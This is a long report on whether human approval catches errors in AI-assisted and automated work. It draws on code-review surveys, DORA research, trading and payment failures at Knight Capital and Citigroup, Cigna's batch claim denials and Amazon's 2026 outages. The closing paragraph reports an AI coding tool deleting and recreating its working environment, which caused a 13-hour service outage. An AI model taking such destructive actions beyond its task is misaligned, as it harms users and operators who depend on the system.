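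Patient death rates stayed roughly the same after the tool arrived, while the number of these scans per radiologist nearly doubled, from 5.3 a month to 10.4. Ten scans a month is a small part of a radiologist's work, so this does not mean that total workload doubled. Death rates, like reverts, are a blunt measure. Most patients in the study had no clot, so a few more missed clots would hardly change the death rate.

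Follow-up scans offer another partial check. Some patients were scanned again within 30 days after a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the tool had not flagged. Neither the radiologist nor the tool found a clot on 54% of these new scans. The original diagnosis may have been wrong in some of these cases, but treatment may have cleared the clot in others. Only 3.8% of all patients returned for another scan within 30 days, and they were probably not typical.

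After five years of use, some radiologists still rejected half of the clots that the tool flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also measured how often radiologists moved the cursor over an alert, as a sign of attention. Radiologists who hovered over about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of the tool's positive findings. Agreement was 81% both among those who hovered over only 8% of alerts and among those who hovered over 45%. The 8% group may have been ignoring the tool while the 45% group examined its findings closely, but a hospital that tracked only overrides would see no difference between them.

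## Surveys and interviews with reviewers

The software company's records could not show why reviewers approved more changes without comment. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers at a different company, a large multinational software maker, about their work. The paper does not name the company, though three of the four authors work at Microsoft.

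### Reviewers at a large software company

Newman and colleagues first interviewed 24 developers, most of them among the busiest reviewers in two large code repositories. They turned the themes of those interviews into a survey and e-mailed it to 28,130 people picked at random from those who had recently commented on code. About 9% of them gave usable responses (2,590 in all), including some who stopped partway, and 6% finished the survey. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review.

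Of the 322 people who answered, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. The number of answers was small because different groups got different questions, and only people who had worked before AI-assisted coding got the before-and-after questions. The sampling error on the 71% is about five points either way. The low response rate could matter more, since people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to open the e-mail.

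The figure is also hard to interpret because reviewers in different situations could truthfully agree with the survey's statement. Some interviewees said that AI tools now fix small faults, which leaves reviewers free to think about design. Others had too much code to read line by line and had to choose what to look at. Answers to other questions suggest that many reviewers were short of time.

| What reviewers experienced | At least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often than before AI |
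|---|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| They felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| They reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked context they needed | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Descriptions of changes improved, perhaps because AI tools write them when authors would not have bothered. But interviewees complained that these descriptions often omit why the author made the change. Asking the author does not always help. One reviewer said he gets the answer "AI just did this and I left it like that".

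Reviewers can also no longer quickly judge risk by who submitted the code. They used to read a careful colleague's code lightly, but they cannot tell how closely that colleague looked at it. One interviewee now gives every pull request the scrutiny he would give an intern's. Others ration their attention. In the survey, 57% concentrated on selected parts of a pull request and 36% adjusted their attention to the risk. Bartolucci and Vivo's model predicts this rationing, but the survey could not measure whether reviewers focused on the right changes.

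Code review also seems more tiring. Among respondents, 56% said it left them more mentally drained than before, while 24% disagreed, and 53% said they had less patience and focus for it.

Of all respondents, 82% had used AI to help with review. 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse, while 68% said they reviewed faster with it and 11% said slower. Yet 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume of reviews than before AI-assisted coding, and only 22% found it easier. Newman and colleagues used four measures of how much people used AI for review and how often they saw AI-generated comments. None was associated with less difficulty keeping up, and people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty.

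This result doesn't show that AI slows reviewers down, because those with the most to read have the strongest reason to try it. One interviewee built his own review agent because reviews could have filled eight hours a day. The people who had never used AI for review may work in teams with less to review. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that AI review has already solved the overload that AI coding created. After relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient.

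### What reviewers say helps

Newman and colleagues listed 14 measures other than AI review and let respondents pick the two most helpful. These came out on top:

| Measure | Had used it or seen it used | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Tell reviewers what the author intended and decided | 36% | 26% |
| Write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
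| Have management encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| Request review only when a change is ready | 41% | 15% |

Only 11% of respondents put assigning more people or hours to review in their top two measures, although 31% had seen it tried. Respondents chose among measures they had used, so an uncommon measure could not score highly. For example, only 12% had come across training or knowledge-sharing sessions, and 10% put them in their top two.

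The favourite measure moves work from the reviewer to the author. It should shorten the queue if authors remove obvious faults first, but it adds no independent check. Li and Hai found that repeated runs of one model agree closely, so an author may gain little from an AI reviewer built on the model that wrote the code. Respondents also ranked the measures as reviewers, and they might be less keen on the extra work when they are the authors. Newman and colleagues caution that reported helpfulness does not demonstrate effectiveness.

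Interview and survey results sometimes differed. Interviewees, most of whom had unusually heavy review loads, complained that the same mistakes kept recurring and that authors handled their comments badly. Among survey respondents, 32% said repeated mistakes had become less common and 24% said more common. Similarly, 31% said changes that failed to address their comments had become less common and 24% said more common. The busiest reviewers may well have been right about their own work, but their experience was not typical.

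### What developers write in public

People who write about code review online are even less likely to be typical. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied such writing in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* because records of code review had given them contradictory answers. In their analysis of public projects, AI-written changes received more independent review than other changes if they counted the developer who had started the AI agent as a reviewer, and less if they counted that developer as the author.

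The researchers collected 38,709 documents, mostly Reddit threads, along with blog posts and trade articles. They used language models to filter these for relevance and label the arguments in a sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. They then combined the arguments by hand into a map of 26 factors and 67 links between them. The map is a theory of what might be happening, based on people's claims, and the researchers present it for others to test.

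In the usual account, reviewers skim as the volume of code grows, and the load also makes them less willing to do the job well. Skimming is more dangerous with AI-written code because the code looks polished, which makes reviewers less wary. The code also comes without a human author's reasons, so a conscientious reviewer has to reconstruct them.

Some of the writing describes a slower decline in teams' ability to review code. Developers learn how a system works partly by reviewing changes to it, so a team that skims changes now may be less able to review them later. One writer compared concentrating on design and intent to tasting a dish instead of reviewing the recipe. This approach does not prevent the decline, because reviewers can study a change's purpose closely without learning how the code achieves it.

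Newman and colleagues' survey only partly supports this account. Most respondents said that review had become less of a chance to mentor authors (62% agreed and 19% disagreed), but they split almost evenly on whether it had become less valuable for understanding the codebase (43% to 38%).

Agarwal and colleagues report that writers disagree about whether fully automated review improves code quality, whether it improves security, and whether review policies slow changes down. Agarwal and colleagues think the effect on speed depends on the policy, because requiring a person's approval for every change lengthens the wait, while requiring it only for important changes can shorten it.

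Strong opinions are over-represented in this material because writing is voluntary. Developers who have just spent a weekend repairing an AI-written change, or who are enthusiastic about a new tool, have more reason to post than those whose reviews go much as they did last year. Companies that sell coding agents or review software also publish articles to attract customers, and the study's sources deliberately included their websites alongside more neutral ones. One quoted passage credits CodeRabbit, an AI review product, with catching about 82% of planted bugs, which the study reports as someone's argument without testing it.

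Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge these biases, and add that some of the documents may themselves be AI-written. They paired search queries with opposite ones and had the language models read each text from critical, appreciative and neutral viewpoints. This helps to include both sides, but it cannot show how many developers are on each. Among Newman and colleagues' respondents, hardly anyone thought that AI had made their reviews worse. The online dispute is mainly about a different question, whether to replace human reviewers altogether, but it could still make reviewers seem more divided about AI than they are.

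### An older finding about outside approval

Complaints about slow approval are older than AI coding. Many companies require a change advisory board, a group outside the development team, to approve software changes before release. A series of surveys now associated with the research programme DORA produced the well-known finding that such boards slow delivery without reducing failures, though the wording of the finding changed over time.

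Continuous Delivery's *the 2014 state of devops report is here* (2014), a blog post by one of that report's co-authors, said that outside approval considerably affected throughput compared with peer review, "while doing almost nothing to improve stability". Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014) drew on more than 9,200 responses, but it measured stability by how quickly teams recovered from a failure. It also found no strong correlation between the share of changes that failed and any specific practice. If approval boards showed no strong correlation with that share, the same was therefore true of automated testing, which the report recommends.

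In DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, which had almost 1,000 respondents, those whose organisations required an outside body or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA also tested whether formal approval was associated with lower failure rates and found "no evidence to support this hypothesis". Earlier in the report, DORA wrote that heavyweight approval was "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would mean fewer failures, but this is probably a slip. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, reported no correlation between outside approval and the failure rate.

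The 2019 survey is better evidence that outside approval had no visible benefit than that it did harm. Slow, infrequent releases partly define a low performer, so a board that meets every two weeks almost guarantees some association between outside approval and low performance. Companies with fragile software may also be more likely to set up boards. DORA notes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, yet it concludes that this will make things worse. A survey taken at one time cannot establish whether the approvals or the failures came first, and the failure rates were respondents' own estimates.

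DORA still recommended that a teammate approve every change during development, so that authors could not approve their own work, and that automated tests catch faults early. DORA's *streamlining change approval*, a guidance page that still repeats the 2019 result, explains that people far removed from a change might not understand its implications. Fama and Jensen made a similar point about knowledge that is hard to pass on.

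Team Topologies also quotes a review of financial firms in which boards approved over 90% of the major changes they considered, and some boards rejected none in 2019. Teams may have submitted only changes they expected to pass, but a board that never rejects anything takes a lot of effort to run if its only benefit is encouraging teams to prepare.

More recent DORA research weakens one argument for lighter approval. In 2019, the fastest teams also had the fewest failures, which suggested that companies could speed up without losing stability. The 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 respondents (Harvey and DeBellis, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, 2025) linked greater AI use to both faster delivery and more instability. Baolin and Harvey, in *Balancing AI tensions*, consider that result alongside 1,110 written comments from Google engineers. The engineers described spending the time they saved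 writing code on checking it, and faster authors often created more work for reviewers. Baolin and Harvey suggest that companies reconsider what code review is for and whether other techniques, such as automated tests, could do part of the job.

### Directors' answers and reviewers' blind spots

Many surveys of managers and directors come from consultancies that also sell advice on the subject. *The Board's Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026), an article by the law firm A&O Shearman, cites a KPMG survey of more than 2,100 senior leaders in 20 countries. Only 11% said their organisations were turning AI into measurable outcomes at scale. Of that group of roughly 230 people, over 80% reported having the governance in place to manage AI risk, including coverage by the board. The article presents governance as the difference between successful companies and the rest, but gives no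 comparable figure for the other 89%. A director's statement that governance is in place also doesn't show whether anyone could have stopped a particular bad decision.

Reviewers can say whether they felt hurried, which shortcuts they took and what they think their job has become, but not which errors they missed. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described an AI-written fix that introduced a fault in the mail view people nearly always use, and the team noticed the fault only after merging the fix. A rarer fault might have stayed hidden, and the reviewer would have remembered that pull request as a good one. The 78% who said AI had improved their reviews were judging from the problems they saw, so a fault that both they and the AI missed could not have lowered their opinion.

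## Case reports from trading, payments and insurance claims

Reviewers cannot report the errors they missed, but a regulator or a court may reconstruct an error minute by minute when it costs enough money. Some of the best-documented cases come from finance, and two of them happened too slowly for speed to explain them.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost it more than $460 million. In a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the fault to a routine update. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

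The update changed SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It added code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that began that day. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that made Power Peg stop once an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg afterwards.

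Knight began installing the new code on its eight SMARS servers on 27 July. A technician missed one of them, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to exchanges long after it had bought or sold enough shares. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second.

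No one can approve 1,500 trades a second, so the assumption that decisions arrive no faster than people can read them had failed before anyone at Knight noticed a problem. The assumption that decisions are separate events also failed, because each small order was unremarkable and the harm came from their total. The account that collected the unexplained shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing in the system enforced it. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so the account would have passed its limit almost at once.

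Knight had time to prevent the loss before the scheme began. A second technician could have compared the eight servers, and the SEC thinks a simple double-check of this kind could have averted the episode. This check would have applied the maker-checker rule to software installation, and the speed of trading did not stop Knight from doing it.

Knight had another opportunity on the morning itself. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". A person could easily have kept up with them, since they came roughly once a minute until the market opened. But Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

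After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up. Their monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them already. It also lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account mixed shares from several sources, staff could not quickly work out where the new ones came from or why the position was growing.

Knight's technology team learned of the problem but had no procedure for responding and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so it looked for the cause while SMARS went on trading. At one point, it removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused the reused flag to switch on Power Peg on those servers as well.

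The final loss averages about $10 million for each of the 45 minutes spent on diagnosis. When delay is that expensive, it makes sense to disconnect first and investigate afterwards, but a technician is unlikely to cut a large broker off from the market unless she already knows she has the authority to do so.

### Automatic limits before the order

The SEC had adopted a rule for this kind of danger in November 2010. The market access rule, or Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges. It requires controls that stop two kinds of order before they reach the market:

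- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a total credit or capital limit set in advance;
- orders that look like mistakes, because their price or size is out of range, individually or over a short period, or because they duplicate other orders.

Under the rule, people set the limits beforehand, when there is time to think, so nobody has to approve each order or notice a breach on a screen. They must also review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them. The capital limit applies to total exposure, so splitting a large exposure into many small orders does not get around it.

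Most of the rule had applied to Knight for more than a year before the loss. Knight's compliance department had assessed the firm's controls and found them adequate. According to the SEC, the department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

The chief executive's certificate for 2012 was also defective. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepts that this was an unintentional drafting error that the chief executive did not notice. A supporting report with statements from eight senior employees contained a similar error. The wording did not cause the loss, but nine people signed these documents in an annual exercise unrelated to fast trading.

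Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, and the SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule. The case is good evidence that human checks after the event can be too slow, but weaker evidence that automatic limits work, because Knight did not have the ones it needed. A later error at Citigroup shows what such limits do when a firm has some of them.

### Citigroup, May 2022

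On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the error that followed. The order screen had one field for the value of a basket of shares and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created a $444 billion basket of 349 stocks.

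The trader checked the total, but the displayed figure made the mistaken basket look correct. The field that normally showed the basket's value depended on an outside price feed that was not working, so the software substituted a price of minus 1 and displayed minus 58,000,000. The trader, who expected to see 58 million, carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were soft blocks, which a trader may override, but 65 were hard blocks, which a trader may not, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large British banks and investment firms. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without reading the whole list. A warning at the bottom concerned the basket's total value, but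 because of the missing data it showed only that the total could not be found.

After the warnings, a final confirmation box showed a single total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK". The volume of warnings therefore doesn't fully explain the error. Habit may have contributed. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader told the bank that traders saw the pop-up frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. An internal audit that August had also found that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides were appropriate.

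No second person approved the order. The trader who had made the error responded to the pop-up while still relying on the wrong figure. Automatic controls held back most of the basket.

| What happened to the orders | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
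| They remained open until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Hard blocks and automatic suspensions stopped 93% of the basket by value. The system refused seven orders because data was missing and markets were closed, so those orders were stopped more by luck than by control. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

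The losses would probably have been much larger if the software had sold faster. The trader had picked an algorithm that spread sales over the rest of the day, so almost all of the order was still unsold 14 minutes later. Knight's software and Citigroup's both traded without a person approving each trade, but the slower schedule gave Citigroup a much better chance of stopping the sales.

The hard blocks missed so much because they applied to each stock separately. One cancelled any order above $2 billion, but the 291 orders that got through averaged about $670 million each. The assumption that decisions are separate events failed here much as it does when someone splits an invoice. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the London desk had none. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have stopped the whole order.

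Within two weeks, Citigroup introduced a $4 billion limit on baskets in London and cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million. The basket limit is still about 70 times what the trader meant to sell. A $1 billion error spread over enough stocks could still pass both hard limits, and catching it would then depend on the trader reading a warning.

Another control suspended trading in a stock when its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% when the pandemic unsettled markets in March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. Elsewhere in the equities business, traders changed the size limit on a price-quoting system about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, and 31 of the changes were increases. The PRA reports that the traders didn't know they needed approval. Automatic limits reduce the number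 of decisions that people must approve, but they make each change to a limit matter more.

### Who noticed the error

Two teams were supposed to watch the trading as it happened. The staff who normally monitored such orders were on scheduled leave, and another desk was covering for them. Within six seconds, 284 alerts about unusually large orders appeared on the covering desk's screen. Its staff did not escalate them. They were answering clients' questions about the falling market, and they called other trading desks and checked newswires to find out what had caused the fall. They did not at first consider that an order from their own bank might be the cause.

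A separate risk team used monitoring software that had filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later. The risk team could not see most of the evidence, and the people who could see it were doing an unfamiliar job and had another explanation in mind. These problems, rather than a long queue, explain the delay.

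The trader found the mistake at 9:07 while using a different system to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade. The system should have shown a positive exposure to share prices of about $1.1 billion, but it showed a negative exposure of $800 million that was growing quickly. Rechecking the order had not revealed the mistake because the order contained the misleading figure, whereas the second system recorded what the bank had actually sold.

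The two regulators fined Citigroup almost £62 million in total, after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA treated the failure as more serious because audits, earlier incidents and its own feedback had pointed to weak trading controls.

### Citigroup's two payment errors

Two other Citigroup errors involved no fast trading software. In August 2020, the bank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to pass $7.8 million of interest on to the lenders. Instead, it wired them more than $900 million of its own money, equal to the outstanding principal (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2022).

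One person entered the transfer, a second checked it, and a third gave final approval. According to the federal district court's 2021 judgment, all three believed that changing one field in the payment software would keep the principal inside the bank, but they needed to change three fields.

Three independent reviewers would rarely all have missed the same error, but these three misunderstood the software in the same way, so the second and third added almost nothing. They had enough time to read the decision, but the check failed because it relied on proposers and reviewers making mistakes independently.

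A simple limit on size might not have stopped the transfer either. Revlon owed this amount, so the transfer looked like an early repayment of the loan. Some lenders kept the money, and the district court ruled that they could, since they had not been on notice of a mistake. An appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022, more than two years after Citigroup's own staff had approved the payment, and the lenders had to return about $500 million.

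The error in April 2024 was far larger but did almost no damage. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), which carries the Financial Times' investigation, describes four payments totalling $280 to a customer's account in Brazil. A check for possible sanctions violations had stopped them. Staff quickly cleared them, but they remained stuck in the system. The technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. Its amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete but did not.

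A second official at Citigroup checked the entry and missed the mistake. The bank processed it at the start of the next business day and credited the customer with $81 trillion. Ninety minutes later, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances, and the bank reversed the entry several hours after that.

A third person is not always enough to catch an error, since the Revlon transfer also passed three people. The third employee in 2024 caught the error by looking at account balances rather than approving the same entry again, and the trader in 2022 found that year's error in a record of positions. Both checked a separate source, like a reviewer who telephones the supplier instead of consulting the altered supplier file.

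The $81 trillion error was also easier to reverse, because the money moved between two of Citigroup's own ledger accounts, while the Revlon money went to outside lenders who had reasons to keep it. Citigroup told the Financial Times that its controls would also have stopped any money from leaving the bank. Gulf News' *Citi accidentally credits client account with $81 trillion* quotes the bank's statement that a payment of this size could not have gone through. That is plausible for so large a sum, but less reassuring about errors of a few million dollars, which would look like ordinary business.

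These two cases show that approval chains can fail even when machines do not make decisions too quickly. Reviewers can share an error at any speed, but the system's speed affects how much damage occurs before someone with different information notices. Knight's loss grew to hundreds of millions of dollars in less time than Citigroup took to notice a single bad entry in its ledgers.

In response to the 2024 error, Citigroup said it would continue to eliminate manual processes and automate controls. An automatic limit would have helped with an $81 trillion typing error. But the employee was using the backup screen because the usual process had failed, and the trader in 2022 had entered the basket directly because another calculation tool was unavailable. More automation may leave people with only the unusual cases, on screens they hardly know. Companies might therefore benefit more from fixing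 or testing their backup screens than from adding another approver.

### Cigna's batches of denials

The trading and payments companies wanted their reviewers to catch errors, but the review process at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, left doctors little to review. In 2023, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported with the Capitol Forum on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The report relied on internal documents and interviews with former employees, most of them unnamed.

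Cigna's PxDx software compares the test or treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it acceptable, and marks the claim for denial if the patient's diagnosis is not on the list. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Former employees said that Cigna's doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

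According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 of them. At five minutes a claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, or the full working time of about 75 doctors for those two months.

The doctors could not have read the claims at that rate, and this was not an unexpected result of the software. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed the system, told ProPublica that requiring doctors to review each denial would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more of them. According to former executives, an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims than to examine them.

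A 2014 company presentation shows how PxDx changed that calculation. Cigna expected that adding a test for nerve damage to the list would let it refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 a claim, less than the cost of a proper review, so the refusals saved money only if nobody spent much time on them.

The doctors' signatures were also misleading about who had made the decision. A patient received a letter signed by a named doctor, but the people who wrote the list had in effect settled the outcome. The doctor had not seen the file and could not reconstruct the medical reasons, so two assumptions failed together. PxDx is a fairly clear example, from another industry, of the pattern Singh described in banks.

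Appeals could reveal errors, since the denials concerned payment for care that patients had already received, but Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. The test had confirmed that he was deficient. A different Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although doctors document a deficiency by testing for it. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test.

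One successful appeal cannot show how many denials were wrong. After the report, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote to Cigna for a congressional committee. She cited a different process, in which patients seek approval before treatment, where about 80% of the denials at issue were overturned, ProPublica reported. If PxDx denials were at all similar, she wrote, patients were paying for care that Cigna should have covered. Her suspicion is reasonable, but people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so a reversal rate among appeals would overstate the share of all denials that were wrong.

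Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the system automatically approves claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It also said that the description of doctors refusing claims without examining them was "incorrect", and that the process denies payment after treatment, not the treatment itself. It did not answer detailed questions about the figures.

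This reply points to a gap in the evidence, because the number of claims that PxDx approved is unknown. If it approved 20 million and marked 300,000 for denial, it might have been a fast and mostly helpful payment system. But the approvals would not show that a doctor had reviewed the other 300,000. Ron Howrigon, another former Cigna executive, pointed out that Cigna had been paying these claims before it introduced the system.

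Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in a federal court in California. They alleged that Cigna broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim, according to The Hospitalist. In March 2025, the court dismissed some of their legal claims and allowed others to proceed. It ruled on whether the allegations could support a lawsuit and did not decide whether they were true.

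### What published failures leave out

Case reports are a poor guide to how often review works. Suppose a bank makes 10 million payments a year, one in 1,000 contains an error, and second checkers catch 99% of the errors. The checkers stop 9,900 bad payments and miss 100. If two of the missed errors are dramatic enough to reach the newspapers, readers will learn about those two but not about the 9,900 that were caught.

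Even serious failures can remain private if the company recovers the money. Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 the year before, according to an internal report that the Financial Times saw. Former regulators and risk managers told the newspaper that near misses of this size were unusual in American banking. Banks do not have to report them, so there are no comprehensive public figures to confirm that claim.

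The errors that people discover are also unlikely to be typical. An $81 trillion credit distorts a bank's balances, and a falling market makes traders look for a cause. If the employee in 2024 had credited $2,800 instead of $280, perhaps nobody would have noticed. Case reports therefore cover large, sudden losses better than small errors that add up over years.

Regulators investigate to decide whether a company broke the rules, and they already know the outcome. The importance of the 97 e-mails is easier to see after tracing the fault than on a morning when staff were receiving many others. The SEC's finding that a double-check could have caught the missed server is convincing, because the two versions of the code were clearly different. Its claim that better use of the e-mails could have prevented the loss is less certain, because someone would still have had to work out what "Power Peg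 disabled" meant and act before 9:30. The findings also come from settlements, in which the company had reasons to stop arguing.

A firm that responds to a single incident may choose too narrow a remedy. In October 2011, ten months before its large loss, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used data from a weekend test to generate prices. Knight limited that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised Knight for preventing a repeat of that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

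## Case reports from technology companies and AI laboratories

Regulators could make Knight and Citigroup hand over their records, but accounts of failures at technology companies rest mostly on leaked documents and the companies' replies. Amazon's reply contradicts the leaked documents on whether a new approval rule existed.

### Amazon and the approval rule it denies

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. Amazon blamed a faulty "software code deployment". Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a Financial Times count of four serious incidents on the retail site in one week.

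Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of technology for Amazon's store, asked staff to attend a normally optional weekly operations meeting on 10 March. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, the briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents" in recent months. Treadwell wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

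Amazon disputed this in a public reply. It said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that the engineer in that case had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki. It also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false, and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its first claims. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon also told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

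The two accounts of AI's role could both be true, because they cover different periods. Roytburg writes that Amazon's reply concerned outages within about a week, while the pattern in the internal document went back to the third quarter of the previous year. She also reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of the document, and that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. A manager might delete such a claim because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong.

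The accounts of the approval rule are harder to reconcile. Treadwell's note may have announced a rule that Amazon never applied, or Amazon may have tightened review of its critical systems for everyone, whether or not they used AI. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 important retail systems that required engineers to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. CNBC obtained documents in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store. If these reports are right, Amazon could have added human approval in March and still truthfully denied having a special rule for AI-assisted work.

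Later coverage often left out the dispute. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated the Financial Times's account of the rule without mentioning Amazon's denial. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* also treated senior review as Amazon's response to the outages, and recommended it to other companies for changes that affect revenue or customers. Neither offered separate evidence that the rule existed.

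### What another approver could have caught at Amazon

If the Financial Times was right, Amazon chose to have its senior engineers spend their time reviewing AI-assisted changes. Suppose one senior engineer reviews the work of six juniors, each of whom submits five such changes a week. At 20 minutes a review, this takes her ten hours a week. If AI tools double the juniors' output, she needs 20 hours, and she will probably start approving some changes without reading them closely, as reviewers at the software company that doubled its output seem to have done.

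The rule would also have depended on engineers reporting when they had used AI. An engineer in a hurry has a reason not to mention it, and many coding tools leave no trace in the finished change. The rule would not have covered senior engineers' own AI-assisted changes.

If Amazon's account is right, a second approver might not have helped in the one incident that involved AI. The change contained no AI-written code, so it would have looked to her like ordinary human work. She could have caught the mistake if she knew the wiki was out of date. But if she had checked the change against that wiki, she would have approved it, just as a manager would approve an invoice that matched an altered supplier file.

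Amazon said the cause of this incident was "unrelated to AI" because its systems had let one user's error spread more widely than it should have. That is debatable, since the engineer made what Skitka called a commission error, to which both the tool's bad advice and the failure to check it contributed. But Amazon's description does suggest a remedy other than approval, which is to limit how much of the store one change can affect. This works even when every reviewer has read the same bad advice, much as a limit on the value of a whole basket would have stopped Citigroup's order in London.

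Amazon told The Register that it had no compelling evidence of incidents being more common with AI tools, but it did not supply data that outsiders could analyse (*Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*). A count of incidents is not enough, because if engineers use AI for 80% of changes, about 80% of failed changes will involve AI even if it makes no difference to the risk. One AI-related incident out of four would then make AI look unusually safe, though four incidents are far too few to support any conclusion. Amazon could settle part of the argument by using its own records to compare failures per change with and without AI, ideally for similar changes by the same engineers.

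It would also need to consider who was left to do the reviewing. Several engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had increased the number of urgent incidents their units faced each day, but Amazon disputed the connection. The company had cut roughly 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, mostly middle managers according to Roytburg, and another 16,000 in January. Junior staff often escalate doubtful cases to middle managers.

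### An existing rule that did not apply

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let an AI coding tool called Kiro change a system that customers used to calculate their costs. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working in, and the service was down for 13 hours. Amazon described the outage as an extremely limited event that affected one service in parts of mainland China.

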